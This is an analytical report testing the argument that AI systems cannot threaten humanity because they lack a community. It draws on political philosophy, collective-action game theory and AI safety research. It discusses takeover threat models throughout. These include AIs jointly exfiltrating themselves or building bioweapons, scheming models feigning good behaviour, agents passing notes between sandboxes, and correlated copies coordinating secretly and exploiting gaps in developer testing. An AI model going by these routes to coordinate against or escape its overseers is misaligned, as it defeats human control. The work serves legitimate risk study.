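# Are machines harmless if they cannot form a community? The argument and the evidence

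## What the argument says and what it assumes

Some people argue that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems cannot threaten humanity because they cannot form a community. According to this argument from lack of community, each machine is a separate unit with no family or trade union, so machines could never organise a revolt. The argument belongs to a wider debate about AI takeover, which the philosopher Adam Bales describes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* as AI systems taking power so that humans lose theirs. Many people picture a takeover as an uprising, like the one in Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that gave robots their name.

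Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. To overpower humans, many machines would have to act together.
2. Acting together takes a community.
3. Machines are separate units without a community.
4. So machines cannot revolt.
5. So machines are no threat.

A community here is a group whose members recognise one another as members, share norms and loyalties, and last beyond a single task. Coordination, a weaker notion, means actions that fit together towards a result, whether or not the actors talk, know one another or form a community. A revolt is joint action by many machines to take power from humans. Given these definitions, (4) follows from (2) and (3) alone. Premise (1) rules out a single machine taking power by itself.

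Some researchers who worry about AI would grant part of (1). *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify the claim that their systems are safe, treats joint misbehaviour as the harder case. When one system misbehaves alone, its developers have time to tighten their controls before anything worse happens, but they may not have that time when many misbehave at once. For example, AI systems could launch simultaneous cyberattacks to smuggle themselves out of the developer's computers, or pool their insights to develop a bioweapon that none of them could develop alone. Making many attempts at once also raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt had, say, a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of at least one success. Attempts by identical systems would often fail for the same reason, which would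 lower that figure. Joint action is therefore more dangerous than solitary action, but premise (1) needs the stronger claim that no machine could ever succeed alone.

Premise (2) is odd, because people often act together without belonging to a community. Drivers who have never met merge into one lane, for example. Simple robots can do something similar. An article in the magazine Cabinet describes two robots that shared a charging station and a box that drained their energy supply. While one robot charged, the other had to keep pushing against the box. When the second ran low, it went to the station, pushed the first one out and charged. Nobody had programmed the robots to alternate, and nobody could have set the timing in advance, because the properties of the batteries were unknown and changed over time.

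A defender can answer that taking turns at a charger is very different from a revolt. That is fair, but it narrows (2) to joint action that is risky and meets resistance. The defender must then explain why such action requires a community, perhaps using a theory of power or of shared intention. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, leaves open whether such coordination is feasible and asks people whose worry depends on it to say so. The report also describes how AI systems might manage without coordinating. If they have similar values by default, one of them could work towards a later system's escape without first making sure that the later system shared its goals. Similar values would then serve some of the purpose that loyalty serves in a human group.

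### From "no revolt" to "no threat"

Claims (1) to (4) do not imply (5) without the further premise that machines can threaten humanity only by revolting. People who make the argument seldom state this premise, and someone could accept (1) to (4) but reject it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, comes close to making this argument. According to *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he calls the notion of robotic rebellion "silly" because the urge to resent and overthrow a chief evolved in human tribal politics. But he does not conclude that humans are safe. In the same passage, he allows that an AI might try to exterminate humanity, and mocks only the idea that it would make speeches about it.

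Harm can also happen in more ordinary ways. A group of people planning a cyberattack on an unfamiliar target may give up because they lack expertise. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an AI system can remove that obstacle by giving help that looks acceptable piece by piece. The attack can then go ahead without any machine rebelling. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that coordination among AI systems can contribute to a catastrophe but is not necessary for every catastrophe. Systems that share a model or data can make the same error at the same time, and the institutions that depend on them can pass the error along without any AI directing the process. The same work holds that anyone who says a single action could set off such a cascade must specify the action, how the failures would spread and which barriers would have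 to fail. An exception to the hidden premise is therefore easier to imagine than to establish.

### What the "separate units" are

Whether (3) is true depends on what counts as a machine. In *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon*, the roboticists Aylett and Vargas describe the robot arms of a modern assembly line as highly specialised, fixed in place, and so reliant on predictable surroundings that 90% of the factory's cost goes into engineering those surroundings. Such an arm fits (3) about as well as any machine could, because if it works in step with its neighbour, an engineer has timed them to do so.

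The AI systems at the centre of the present debate are built differently. A model is a trained AI system. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are learned in training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Because the weights are data, an operator can load them on many computers at once. Each running instance is a copy, and a popular model runs as thousands of copies at once. Each copy has its own conversation and memory. By default, a copy helping a student with an essay has no access to what another copy with the same weights is drafting for a bank.

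An agent is a copy of a model that someone has set to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next. Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks they can reach, so that their mistakes don't damage anything outside it. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that affect one another's work. One agent may divide a job among the others, several may exchange messages, or they may only edit the same files. The agents can all be copies of one model or run on different models.

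Counting a model's copies by conversation gives thousands of separate units, as (3) requires, while counting them by weights gives one thing running in thousands of places. It is unclear what it would mean for that one thing to lack a community with itself. The factory arm doesn't raise this problem, which may be why (3) sounds obvious to people who think of robots first.

Separateness also does not show that units cannot form a community, since humans have separate bodies and brains and still form communities. For (3) to hold, nothing can tie the units together, and whether that is true of AI agents depends heavily on how people connect them.

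### Three readings of the third premise

"Machines have no community" could be a claim about the present. Researchers can test that claim by reading the messages agents send, running experiments on groups of agents, and studying incidents. Evidence that agents exchange messages would not refute it, since a community also requires mutual recognition, shared norms and a life beyond the task. But a claim about the present supports only the conclusion that machines cannot revolt at present, and people offer the argument as reassurance about the future. The present situation can also change. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, observed that the robots of popular lore, such as Robby, HAL and the Terminator, were nearly always solitary, and that real robots had mostly operated alone too. It suggested that the era of the lone robot might be ending, and showed a Carnegie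 Mellon project on teams of assembly robots.

Others mean that machines could never have a community. This claim makes the conclusion as strong as its defenders want, but it is much harder to support. However long machines go without forming a community, they could still form one later, and one clear case would refute the claim. Support would have to come from a theory of what a community requires and why no machine could supply it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) offers a forecast that points the other way. It treats as plausible a route from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human ability, to superintelligence in which many AGI agents coordinate into complex collective structures. Designers might build these structures on purpose, or they might grow out of markets for AI services. Their collective intelligence might increase with the number of agents and how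 densely they interact, if there is enough computing power. A market is not a community in the sense used here, so the forecast could come true without refuting "never". It would still count against (2), because the agents would be acting together without a community.

The last reading is that machines will have no community if people keep them apart. The relevant evidence concerns engineering and human conduct, namely whether sandboxes hold, whether agents in separate sandboxes find a channel between them, and whether companies that profit from connecting agents will refrain from doing so. Some agents did find such a channel in 2026, when they left one another notes on improvised message boards. On this reading (4) is also conditional, and machines cannot revolt for as long as the separation lasts. A person who defends the argument in this form is no longer giving a reason not to worry,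 but describing a precaution that somebody has to pay for and maintain.

### Who makes the argument

The argument is common in conversation and online comment threads, but no well-known author seems to have set out all five steps and defended them. Many writers have argued that machines will not take over. Chris Malcolm collects such arguments in *Why robots won't rule the world* and calls the takeover idea silly. But the writers who come closest to the argument from lack of community rely on something else.

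Aylett and Vargas base their case on what robots are bad at. Real robots lose their balance, fall downstairs and run out of battery power after an hour or two, and the chatbots one could add to them have no real understanding of language. The claim about chatbots has become outdated faster than the claim about falling downstairs. Aylett and Vargas do not appeal to community in making this case. They also do not go on to conclude (5), since they call automated lethal weapons "a definite threat" and worry about drones that decide which people to kill.

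*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article that the AI researcher Yann LeCun co-wrote, does discuss social life. It argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because intelligence was a key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. Social life is therefore the source of the motive for a takeover, whereas the argument from lack of community treats it as the means. The difference matters because a machine whose user ordered it to seize power would need no drive of its own, but whether it could find accomplices would still be an open question. This article, too, lists other dangers, including economic disruption and weapons in the hands of bad actors.

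Whitby (2000), in *The supposed inevitability of robot domination*, comes closer to (2). He replies to writers who thought that superior intelligence would bring machines to power by arguing that the most intelligent people have never ruled human societies. He cites the social scientist Perri 6 for the view that machines would need far more than intelligence to acquire power, including knowledge of the real world that is very expensive to get. Whitby does not go on to claim that power requires a place in a society and that machines have none. He asks instead why robots would bother to seek power. The key concerns in Perri 6's own article, *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* (2001), are which decisions people should delegate to machines and who is liable for the results.

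The economist Robin Hanson doubts that machines would act together. In *Why Not Wait on AI Risk* he rejects as implausible a claim he attributes to Yudkowsky, that all AGIs would naturally coordinate and merge into a single system, so that competition would no longer keep any of them in check. But Hanson is describing rival machines that already deal with one another. In his view, competition among them protects humans, and machines isolated from one another would not compete.

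### Other reasons for doubting a takeover

People often confuse the argument with the claims that machines lack consciousness, desires or general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, give the most ambitious version of the claim about intelligence. They hold that building an AGI would require emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, that this would require a mathematical model able to predict the system's behaviour, and that no such model is possible for a system as complex as the brain. They conclude that there will be no AGI, and that no machine will match even a crow in general ability. They add that machines have no will and so cannot want to take over, and that a computer's consciousness exists only because observers ascribe it, much as a piece of paper is worth a dollar only because people treat it as money.

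Two imaginary cases show that these claims are separate from the argument from lack of community. In the first, a conscious, brilliant and ambitious machine has no contact with any other machine. Landgrebe and Smith's reasons for calm would no longer apply, but the argument from lack of community would be unaffected. In the second, a million programs reliably act together despite lacking consciousness and general intelligence. Premise (2) or premise (3) would then have to be rejected.

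The two lines of thought overlap in one place, where Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master social interaction. If they were right, the "could never" reading of (3) would have a theory to support it, which it now lacks. But their case rests on the same mathematics, from which they also concluded that conversation machines were doomed to fail. Models now hold long, open-ended conversations, which casts doubt on the premise. Landgrebe and Smith also report the AI researcher François Chollet's view that only a human being who is part of a society can exemplify human intelligence. The argument from lack of community differs in making society a condition of rebelling, and it would apply to machines of any intelligence.

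### Where the sides part

With the rival arguments set aside, the disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Does coordination need a community? If copies of a model can act in step without one, (2) is false, and machines could revolt even though (3) is true.
2. Does great harm need a revolt? If it does not, (5) fails even for someone who grants (1) to (4).
3. Do machines in fact work together? This is a matter of observation, and the answer for one generation of models may not hold for the next.
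4. Can people keep machines apart? The conditional reading of (3) depends on it, and so does any policy that treats isolation as a safeguard.

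## The case that a revolt needs a community

The best case for premise (2), that acting together takes a community, starts from the difference between revolt and low-risk cooperation. Drivers who merge into one lane risk little, and nobody tries to stop them. Rebels risk punishment if they fail, and their opponents will try to divide them, so joining makes sense for each rebel only if enough others will join too. Most of the thinkers a defender can draw on wrote about people, so the defender also has to show that their findings apply to machines.

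### Power and numbers

In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguishes violence from power, which people often confuse. Violence relies on implements, so a few armed people can use it against many. Power is the human ability "not just to act but to act in concert". It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together. A leader is "in power" when a group has empowered him to act in its name, and he loses that power if the group breaks up.

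Numbers alone do not give a group this kind of power. Arendt points out that slaves always outnumbered their master, and she attributes his rule to the "organized solidarity" of the masters, not to better weapons. She cites the Greek writer Xenophon, who praised the city-state because it let citizens act as one another's bodyguards against slaves. A defender of the argument from lack of community can compare machines to the slaves. The copies of a popular model may outnumber the people who run it, but if Arendt is right, they have no power until they act together. Humans are already organized into companies, police forces and governments.

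Arendt's account of revolution also supports the defender. In a contest of arms alone, she argues, governments have always been stronger than rebels. Revolutions succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying, as in Hungary, where weapons changed hands within hours. Even then, somebody has to be ready to take over. In her view, the French students of 1968 brought down a system of government without meaning to, but no revolution followed because nobody except de Gaulle was prepared to seize power. By that standard, machines that all disobeyed at once might cause chaos and still leave humans in charge.

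Other passages in the same book fit premise (2) less well. Arendt mentions a New York subway train whose doors failed. The transit authorities asked the passengers to leave, they refused, and the line shut down for four hours, affecting more than fifty thousand people. These passengers had little in common beyond being on the same train. Arendt also writes that power springs up whenever people "get together and act in concert", without requiring that they already belong to a community. She also allows that robot soldiers might one day let a ruler govern without anyone's support.

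Hobbes writes in *Leviathan* that the weakest person can kill the strongest "either by secret machination or by confederacy" with others in the same danger. Confederacy requires allies, which fits the argument from lack of community, but a poisoner can carry out a secret machination alone. Anyone who holds premise (1), that machines would have to act together, needs to explain why no machine could succeed alone. One reason is that killing one strong man is much easier than overpowering humanity.

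Hobbes's confederates coordinate without forming a community, as this report uses the term. He places them in a state of nature, before any government exists, and only a common danger unites them. They need not share norms or loyalties, and they may fall out as soon as the danger passes.

### Why rebels stay at home

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a shared interest often fails to produce joint action. If a strike wins higher wages, every worker in the factory gets them, including those who kept working. One more striker barely changes the outcome but loses a week's pay. Each worker therefore does best by working while the others strike, and if they all reason this way there is no strike. Olson thought this free-rider problem grew with the size of the group, and that large groups overcame it only through coercion or rewards reserved for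 contributors. Trade unions have used both, making membership compulsory and offering members insurance.

A revolt adds danger to the problem. Suppose there are 100 potential rebels and the revolt succeeds if at least 60 join. A person who joins gains *b* if it succeeds and loses *c* if it fails, while a person who stays home gets nothing either way. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *c*/(*b* + *c*). With *b* = 10 and *c* = 90, the chance of success has to exceed 90%.

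Suppose that each of the 100 people joins with probability 0.5, independently of the others. On average 50 join, and the chance that 60 or more do is about 2.8%. Someone who has decided to join needs 59 of the other 99 to join too, which happens about 3.5% of the time. Joining therefore brings an average loss of about 86.5. Anyone who works this out stays at home, so nobody joins once everyone has worked it out.

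Olson's problem further weakens the incentive to join. If people who stay at home also enjoy the gains, joining benefits a person only when exactly 59 others have joined and the revolt needs one more to succeed. If each of the others decides by coin toss, the chance of that is about 1.3%.

Yet if all 100 joined, each would gain 10 and none would regret it. "Everybody joins" and "nobody joins" are both stable, in the sense that no single person does better by switching. Which of them comes about depends on what people expect of one another, and the odds change fast as those expectations rise:

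| Chance that each of the others joins | Chance of success for someone who joins |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.5% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 65% | 89% |
| 70% | 99% |

So joining can be worthwhile for a rebel who isn't certain that the others will. Each of the others needs to be only a little over 65% likely to join, and a community has several ways to raise that likelihood from 50% to that level.

One thing a community provides is communication, which lets people learn that others are willing to revolt. A public meeting does this better than private letters, because everyone present can see that everyone else has heard. But promises are easy to make, and one from a stranger may not change anyone's estimate of how many will join. Trust makes the promise informative. If all 100 people promise to join, and each believes that any other will keep the promise with a probability of 70%, the revolt is almost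 sure to succeed.

Punishment makes staying at home less attractive. If the group imposes a penalty *f* on those who stay at home, joining is worthwhile when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than −*f*, so the required chance of success falls to (*c* − *f*)/(*b* + *c*). A penalty of 50 lowers it from 90% to 40%, so a 60% chance, which was too low before, would now be enough. Somebody still has to do the punishing, and each member would rather leave that to the rest, so punishment has a free-rider problem of its own. Neighbours who meet every day can handle this more easily than strangers, since they lose little by refusing to trade or talk with a shirker.

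A plot also has to stay secret. If each of 100 conspirators had a 1% chance of informing on the others, the chance that nobody informed would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Adding conspirators therefore makes a plot more likely to be betrayed, whereas adding independent escape attempts makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. In Virginia in 1800, an enslaved blacksmith named Gabriel planned a march on Richmond. A storm delayed it, two enslaved men told their owner about the plan, and the authorities arrested the plotters before they could strike.

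Historians of other risings have found that trust and networks played a part. *Slave Rebellion in Brazil*, by João José Reis, describes the 1835 rising led by African Muslims in the city of Salvador. They had met for prayer and Arabic lessons, and they planned the rising for the end of Ramadan. Several hundred people fought. But acquaintances passed on word of the plan, which reached the authorities the night before, and the rebels had to start early and lost within hours. In *Insurgent Identities*, a study of the Paris Commune of 1871, Roger Gould concluded that ties among neighbours held the insurgents together more than ties of trade did. Many of these neighbours served in the same local battalions of the National Guard.

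Studies of this kind look mostly at people who rebelled or came close, so they don't show how many close-knit groups stayed quiet. The Salvador case also shows that a network can spread a leak as easily as a plan. Still, these histories suggest that the coin-tossing rebels of the game would have done worse. Premise (2) is a good approximation for people under threat of death.

### What it takes to act as "we"

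A defender might go further and claim that machines without a community could not act together at all, however good the odds. Several philosophers and psychologists have asked how acting together differs from merely acting at the same time, and a machine might not meet the standards some of them propose.

The best-known example comes from Searle's *Collective Intentions and Actions* (1990). People are sitting in a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. Each intends only to get out of the rain. On another day, dancers in an outdoor ballet make exactly the same movements because the choreography calls for them, and only the dancers are doing something together. Searle says the difference is that each dancer has an intention of the form "we intend". He denies that any set of "I intend" states adds up to such an intention, even if everybody also knows what everybody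 else intends. He does not believe in group minds, so he places the "we intend" in each dancer's own mind.

Searle also used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that running a program does not by itself give a computer any understanding. If machines have no intentions of their own, they have no we-intentions either, and a thousand of them would no more share a purpose than the people running from the rain.

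Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, treats obligation as central to acting together. If José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José suddenly stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he go on and to rebuke him. It is not obvious that a bystander has the standing to do either. José would also be at fault if he called off the walk without Marta's agreement. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people form when each openly expresses readiness for it and this is common knowledge among them. They are then committed to pursue the goal "as a body", and normally none of them can cancel the commitment alone.

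The commitment can hold even if neither José nor Marta personally wants to reach the bank. Gilbert uses a revolt to show how it moves people to act, writing that "We are storming the Bastille" is enough to explain why someone is rushing forward. In the threshold game, people who feel bound in this way have a reason to go that does not depend on an estimate of *p*.

An AI agent can easily produce the words "count me in", but it is less clear whether a promise could bind it in the same way. It may not be able to owe anything to another agent, and it may process a rebuke as just more text. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory would also have no memory of its promise in later tasks.

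The psychologist Tomasello (2025), in *Shared Intentionality*, builds on Gilbert's idea and asks where the ability came from. He distinguishes joint agency from collective agency. Partners in a joint agency have a common goal, both know it, and each takes a role. Collective agencies are typically cultural groups, whose members can cooperate with strangers because everyone follows the same conventions. Members also enforce the norms on one another, and a person who will not commit to the norms loses standing as a cooperator. Tomasello holds that only humans form either kind of agency, because they came to depend on one another for survival during their evolution.

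Twenty years earlier, Tomasello et al. (2005) argued in *Understanding and sharing intentions* that human-like cooperation requires both an understanding of what others intend and a motivation to share goals and experiences. This may be the most useful idea in the literature for someone who thinks machines could never form a community. A model might predict very well what another agent will do and have no motivation to cooperate with it. Models had no ancestors who needed to cooperate to survive, so they would not inherit this motivation. But developers who train agents to work in teams may be giving them a substitute.

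Some philosophers set a lower standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that two people share an intention if each intends that they do something together, each intends it to come about because of both intentions and through plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. His conditions don't include obligation or fellow feeling. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, likewise argues that we can understand we-intentions using only the concepts that explain individual intention. Pacherie (2007), in *Is collective intentionality really primitive?*, thinks that even Bratman's account requires too much thinking from the participants and looks for a less demanding one. If these philosophers are broadly right, a machine that can plan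 and keep track of other planners already has most of what it needs to share an intention, unless Searle is right that machines don't intend anything.

Even the most demanding of these theories leaves a further gap before premise (2), because people can act together without forming a community. José and Marta could have met that morning. Gilbert says that her account can be extended to people who do not know of one another as individuals. Only Tomasello's collective agency, with its lasting norms and members who enforce them, resembles a community, and he presents it as one of two ways people act together. A defender who relies on this literature can argue that machines lack joint commitments or we-intentions, but that would be a different argument from the one about community.

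### Intelligence as membership of a society

The sociologist Harry Collins argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) that human intelligence is a property of societies, and that individuals draw most of what they know from the groups they live in. He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid around it. Children first learn to speak and to tell right from wrong in a family, then gain more specialised knowledge at school and work. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have no family stage and begin with the written internet, where cranks and authorities appear side by side.

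According to Collins, machines lack the foundation on which the rest depends, a sense that the world is stable and that one should tell the truth about it. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books. One did not seem to exist, and two were altered titles of other people's books. He thinks consciousness would not fix this, because a newborn who could miraculously read and had only the internet for company would form no stable picture of the world either.

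Collins also holds that collective intelligence requires moral integrity, because productive social interaction depends on it. He is not writing about revolts, but his claim adds a point to the defender's case that Arendt and Olson do not. Conspirators have to rely on one another's reports about whether the guard has left or the other group is ready. If they invented facts as fluently as they reported them, a long and dangerous plan would soon fail.

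In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) tested how far models still have this fault. They asked several models to write up a supposed discovery by LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together. Only one or two of the models noticed that neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a system. On this account, physicists learn what to disregard through long face-to-face contact with other experts.

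In their main demonstration, the same researchers gave GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken, ten fringe physics papers on each of two topics. Its answers were fluent, but physicists scored them at or near zero out of ten, while the unaltered model scored six or more. However, the researchers had instructed the model to treat the papers as authoritative, so the low scores are better evidence that it follows instructions than that it has poor judgement.

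Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, consider a puzzle that ChatGPT failed in 2023 and that models solved a year or so later. They attribute the improvement to what humans had since written about the puzzle, or to corrections humans had put in by hand, and conclude that the intelligence is in the humans. Even if they are right, models could still do harm with abilities that came from humans. The text that models learn from also describes chains of command, codes and plots, and a model might use these without belonging to any society. Collins grants that language models come much closer to human socialisation than older programs did, and that later ones might acquire the equivalent of a childhood.

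### Human needs and the needs of any agent

The case is weakest where it moves from humans to machines. Gilbert asks what people mean when they speak of doing something together. A good answer tells us which activities count as joint, but it doesn't settle whether other activities can have the same result. In Searle's park example, the runners and the dancers make identical movements and end up in the same place. If a million machines disabled a power grid in the same minute, the blackout would be just as harmful even if none of them had a we-intention.

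The defender can reply that running from the rain is easy to coordinate because everybody notices the rain at once and nobody guards the shelter. Plans that meet resistance have to change along the way, and dancers can adjust to one another in a way that runners cannot. This shows that the participants must be able to exchange information and revise their plans, but that is a much weaker requirement than being obliged to one another.

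It is unsettled whether even humans need commitment to act together. *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports experiments in which people without philosophical training judged controlled scenarios. Their answers were weak evidence of some link between commitment and joint action, but no evidence that commitment is essential to it. The paper concludes that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, which is a problem for any account that starts from what seems natural to say about José and Marta.

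Animals raise a related difficulty. Other researchers dispute Tomasello's claim that only humans form joint agencies, citing chimpanzees and orangutans. Searle credits many social animals with collective intentions, which Kaufmann (2016), in *Collective Intentionality*, criticises as far too generous. This dispute hardly matters for premise (2). If Searle is right, the capacity to act as "we" does not depend on human culture. A narrower definition of shared intention means that more joint action happens without it. On Tomasello's view, for example, wolves hunt in packs and ants raid other nests without the capacity to act as "we".

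In a later chapter of the same book, Hobbes asks why bees and ants can live together without a government while people cannot. His reasons include that people compete for honour, and that among bees and ants the private good is the same as the common good. People need agreements, and a power to enforce them, because their interests conflict. On this reading, much of what a community provides is a remedy for conflicting interests among humans, and a defender of the argument would have to show that machines have such conflicts too.

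The threshold game builds in that condition. The loss *c* is large because people fear prison and death. An agent that cared little about being switched off might have a *c* of 1 instead of 90. It would then need only about a 9% chance of success, rather than 90%, so each of the others would need to be only a little over 52% likely to join. Agents that all cared only about the same outcome would also have no motive to free ride, because they would have no private interest to protect. The figure of 2.8% also depends on each rebel deciding independently, which copies of one model may not do.

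The human case does apply to some machines. Suppose that rival companies build agents with different goals, that none of these agents can check what another intends, and that their developers will retrain or delete any that try to seize power and fail. If the agents care about being retrained or deleted, they have a lot to lose and little reason to trust one another's promises, and any one of them might do better by reporting the plot to a human. They would need something to keep them cooperating, as trust and punishment do among people. That could be a single operator who gave them all their orders, or perhaps software that carried out each agent's promise automatically, so it would not have to be a community.

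## The case that copies of one model need no community

Copies of one model run on the same weights, so whatever inclines one of them to join a revolt may well incline the others too. Critics of the argument from lack of community can therefore reply that a thousand copies may be closer to one unit than to a thousand. They can also reply that copies could act in step without the trust, promises and punishments that human rebels rely on.

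### A thousand units or one?

The philosopher Dumouchel (2019) argues in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* that several differences between people and AI systems come from the kind of body each has. A person is an individual who is in one place at a time and has something at stake there. Because each person meets the world from a different place, people inevitably disagree. Most AI has no such body. Such a program is part of a larger system, like a bank's network of cash machines, and can do nothing without the rest. It makes little sense to ask where the program is, because its calculations may run on computers in many places. When it screens a million job applicants, it applies "just one uniform point of view" to all of them, whereas human interviewers would sometimes overrule one another.

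Dumouchel calls the worry that machines might take over a distraction from real concerns. In his view, AI consists of many tools that companies and governments built for different purposes, and the tools have no stake in what they do. He adds that this reflects what designers want at present and is not a permanent limit.

He points out that nobody can punish an agent that has no interest of its own in the world. If he is right about stakes, such an agent's loss *c* in the threshold game would be zero, so fear would not stop it from joining. But its gain *b* would also be zero, so it would have no reason to join unless training or somebody's instructions gave it one.

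A thousand copies of a model can count as one unit or as a thousand, depending on the purpose of the count. An operator who switches off one copy leaves 999 running, but a developer who retrains the weights and installs the new version changes them all. The relevant number for a revolt is how many independent decisions the copies make between them.

Statisticians can estimate how many independent forecasters a group is equivalent to. If *N* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the estimate is about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ). *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the errors of agents that bet on the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between agents running on the same model was about 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group did no better than a single agent working alone.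 For a thousand copies, the same formula gives about 1.5, so a head count can be very misleading. Forecasting is far from rebellion, though, and copies that share a gap in their knowledge need not share a willingness to disobey.

Models from different companies also resemble one another more than one would assume. In the same study, the correlation between agents on different models was still about 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern among seven models trading in a simulated financial market. A company that uses a rival's model to check its own therefore gets a less independent check than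 it might expect.

The argument from lack of community has a problem whether a thousand copies count as a thousand units or as one. If they are a thousand, its defender has to show that units so alike still need a community to act together. If they are one, premise (3) is not reassuring, because a single actor already present in a thousand places has less need of accomplices.

### How many copies can run at once

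In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, estimated how many copies of an AI system a developer might run. He imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computers that trained it could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

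The estimate is not evidence about whether the copies would act together. Karnofsky assumes that they would, in order to ask what would happen next, and he suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. His essay therefore shows what would be at stake if premise (2) were false, but gives no reason to reject it.

Published figures for 2026 cover only some of the agents now running. In *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes how it and two partners ran thousands of agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company, which develops the Claude models, were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. If employees work 40 of the 168 hours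 in a week, that is an average of about 1.4 such agents per employee at any moment.

The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work*, a list of its findings, that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, projects that the chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one, though delays in building data centres could push this back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise expects in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the computers used to train a single model could run millions of copies of it.

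These projections reach Karnofsky's range years earlier than he assumed, but for weaker systems. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two strongest on its capability index, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The agents would also be divided among several models and many customers, whereas Karnofsky assumed one developer running one system. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel would dramatically increase AI's abilities.

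### When all the rebels toss one coin

In the threshold game, 100 rebels who each decide by their own coin toss get the 60 they need only 2.8% of the time. If the rebels are copies of one model and always choose alike, a single coin toss in effect determines whether all 100 join or none do, so the chance of success is 50%.

Real copies would probably fall between always choosing alike and always choosing independently. They tend to choose alike because the same weights produce each choice. Suppose they do so a fifth of the time and choose independently otherwise. The chance of success is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2.8%, or about 12%. Even this modest amount of correlated choice makes success more than four times as likely as it would be if the copies always chose independently.

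| How the copies choose | Average number who join | Chance that at least 60 join | Chance that nobody joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always independently | 50 | 2.8% | almost zero |
| Alike a fifth of the time | 50 | 12% | 10% |
| Always alike | 50 | 50% | 50% |

The average number of rebels is 50 in every row. Correlation makes the extremes more likely without making any copy more rebellious, and it raises the chance that no copies join by as much as the chance that all of them do. If a model is disposed to refuse, every copy will refuse, and a thousand more copies would add no danger.

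Whether correlation helps a revolt depends on how willing the rebels are. If each would join with probability 0.7, independent rebels succeed about 99% of the time, but identical ones succeed only 70% of the time because they sometimes all refuse. If each would join with probability 0.01, independent rebels have practically no chance, while identical ones succeed 1% of the time. Developers hope their models are this reluctant. If they are, correlation raises the risk of revolt from negligible to small.

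Acting identically also matters more as numbers grow. With 1,000 independent coin-tossers and a threshold of 600, the chance of success falls below one in a billion, because the total in a large independent group usually stays close to the average. With 1,000 identical copies, the chance is still 50%.

Copies could also keep the plot secret more easily. Assume each member has a 1% chance of informing the authorities. A hundred independent humans would then all stay silent 37% of the time, while a hundred copies that always choose alike would all stay silent 99% of the time and all inform the other 1%.

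Shared weights alone don't guarantee any of this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies given the same text can answer differently. If the weights give each copy a 50% chance of joining and each copy draws its own random number, the copies are as independent as the human coin-tossers, and the revolt succeeds 2.8% of the time. For the chance of success to be 50%, the weights must lead nearly every copy to the same choice, and the 50% then describes an observer's uncertainty about which choice that is.

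Developers can reduce that ignorance. If one copy agrees to join a revolt in a test, the developer learns that all the copies share the fault and can retrain the model before a real revolt. Authorities who catch one human plotter learn much less about the rest. However, a thousand copies refusing in the same test is little better evidence than one copy refusing, because if one refuses, the others will too. To learn more, the developer has to vary the situation. If the model would join in some situation that nobody tested, every copy that meets that situation may join.

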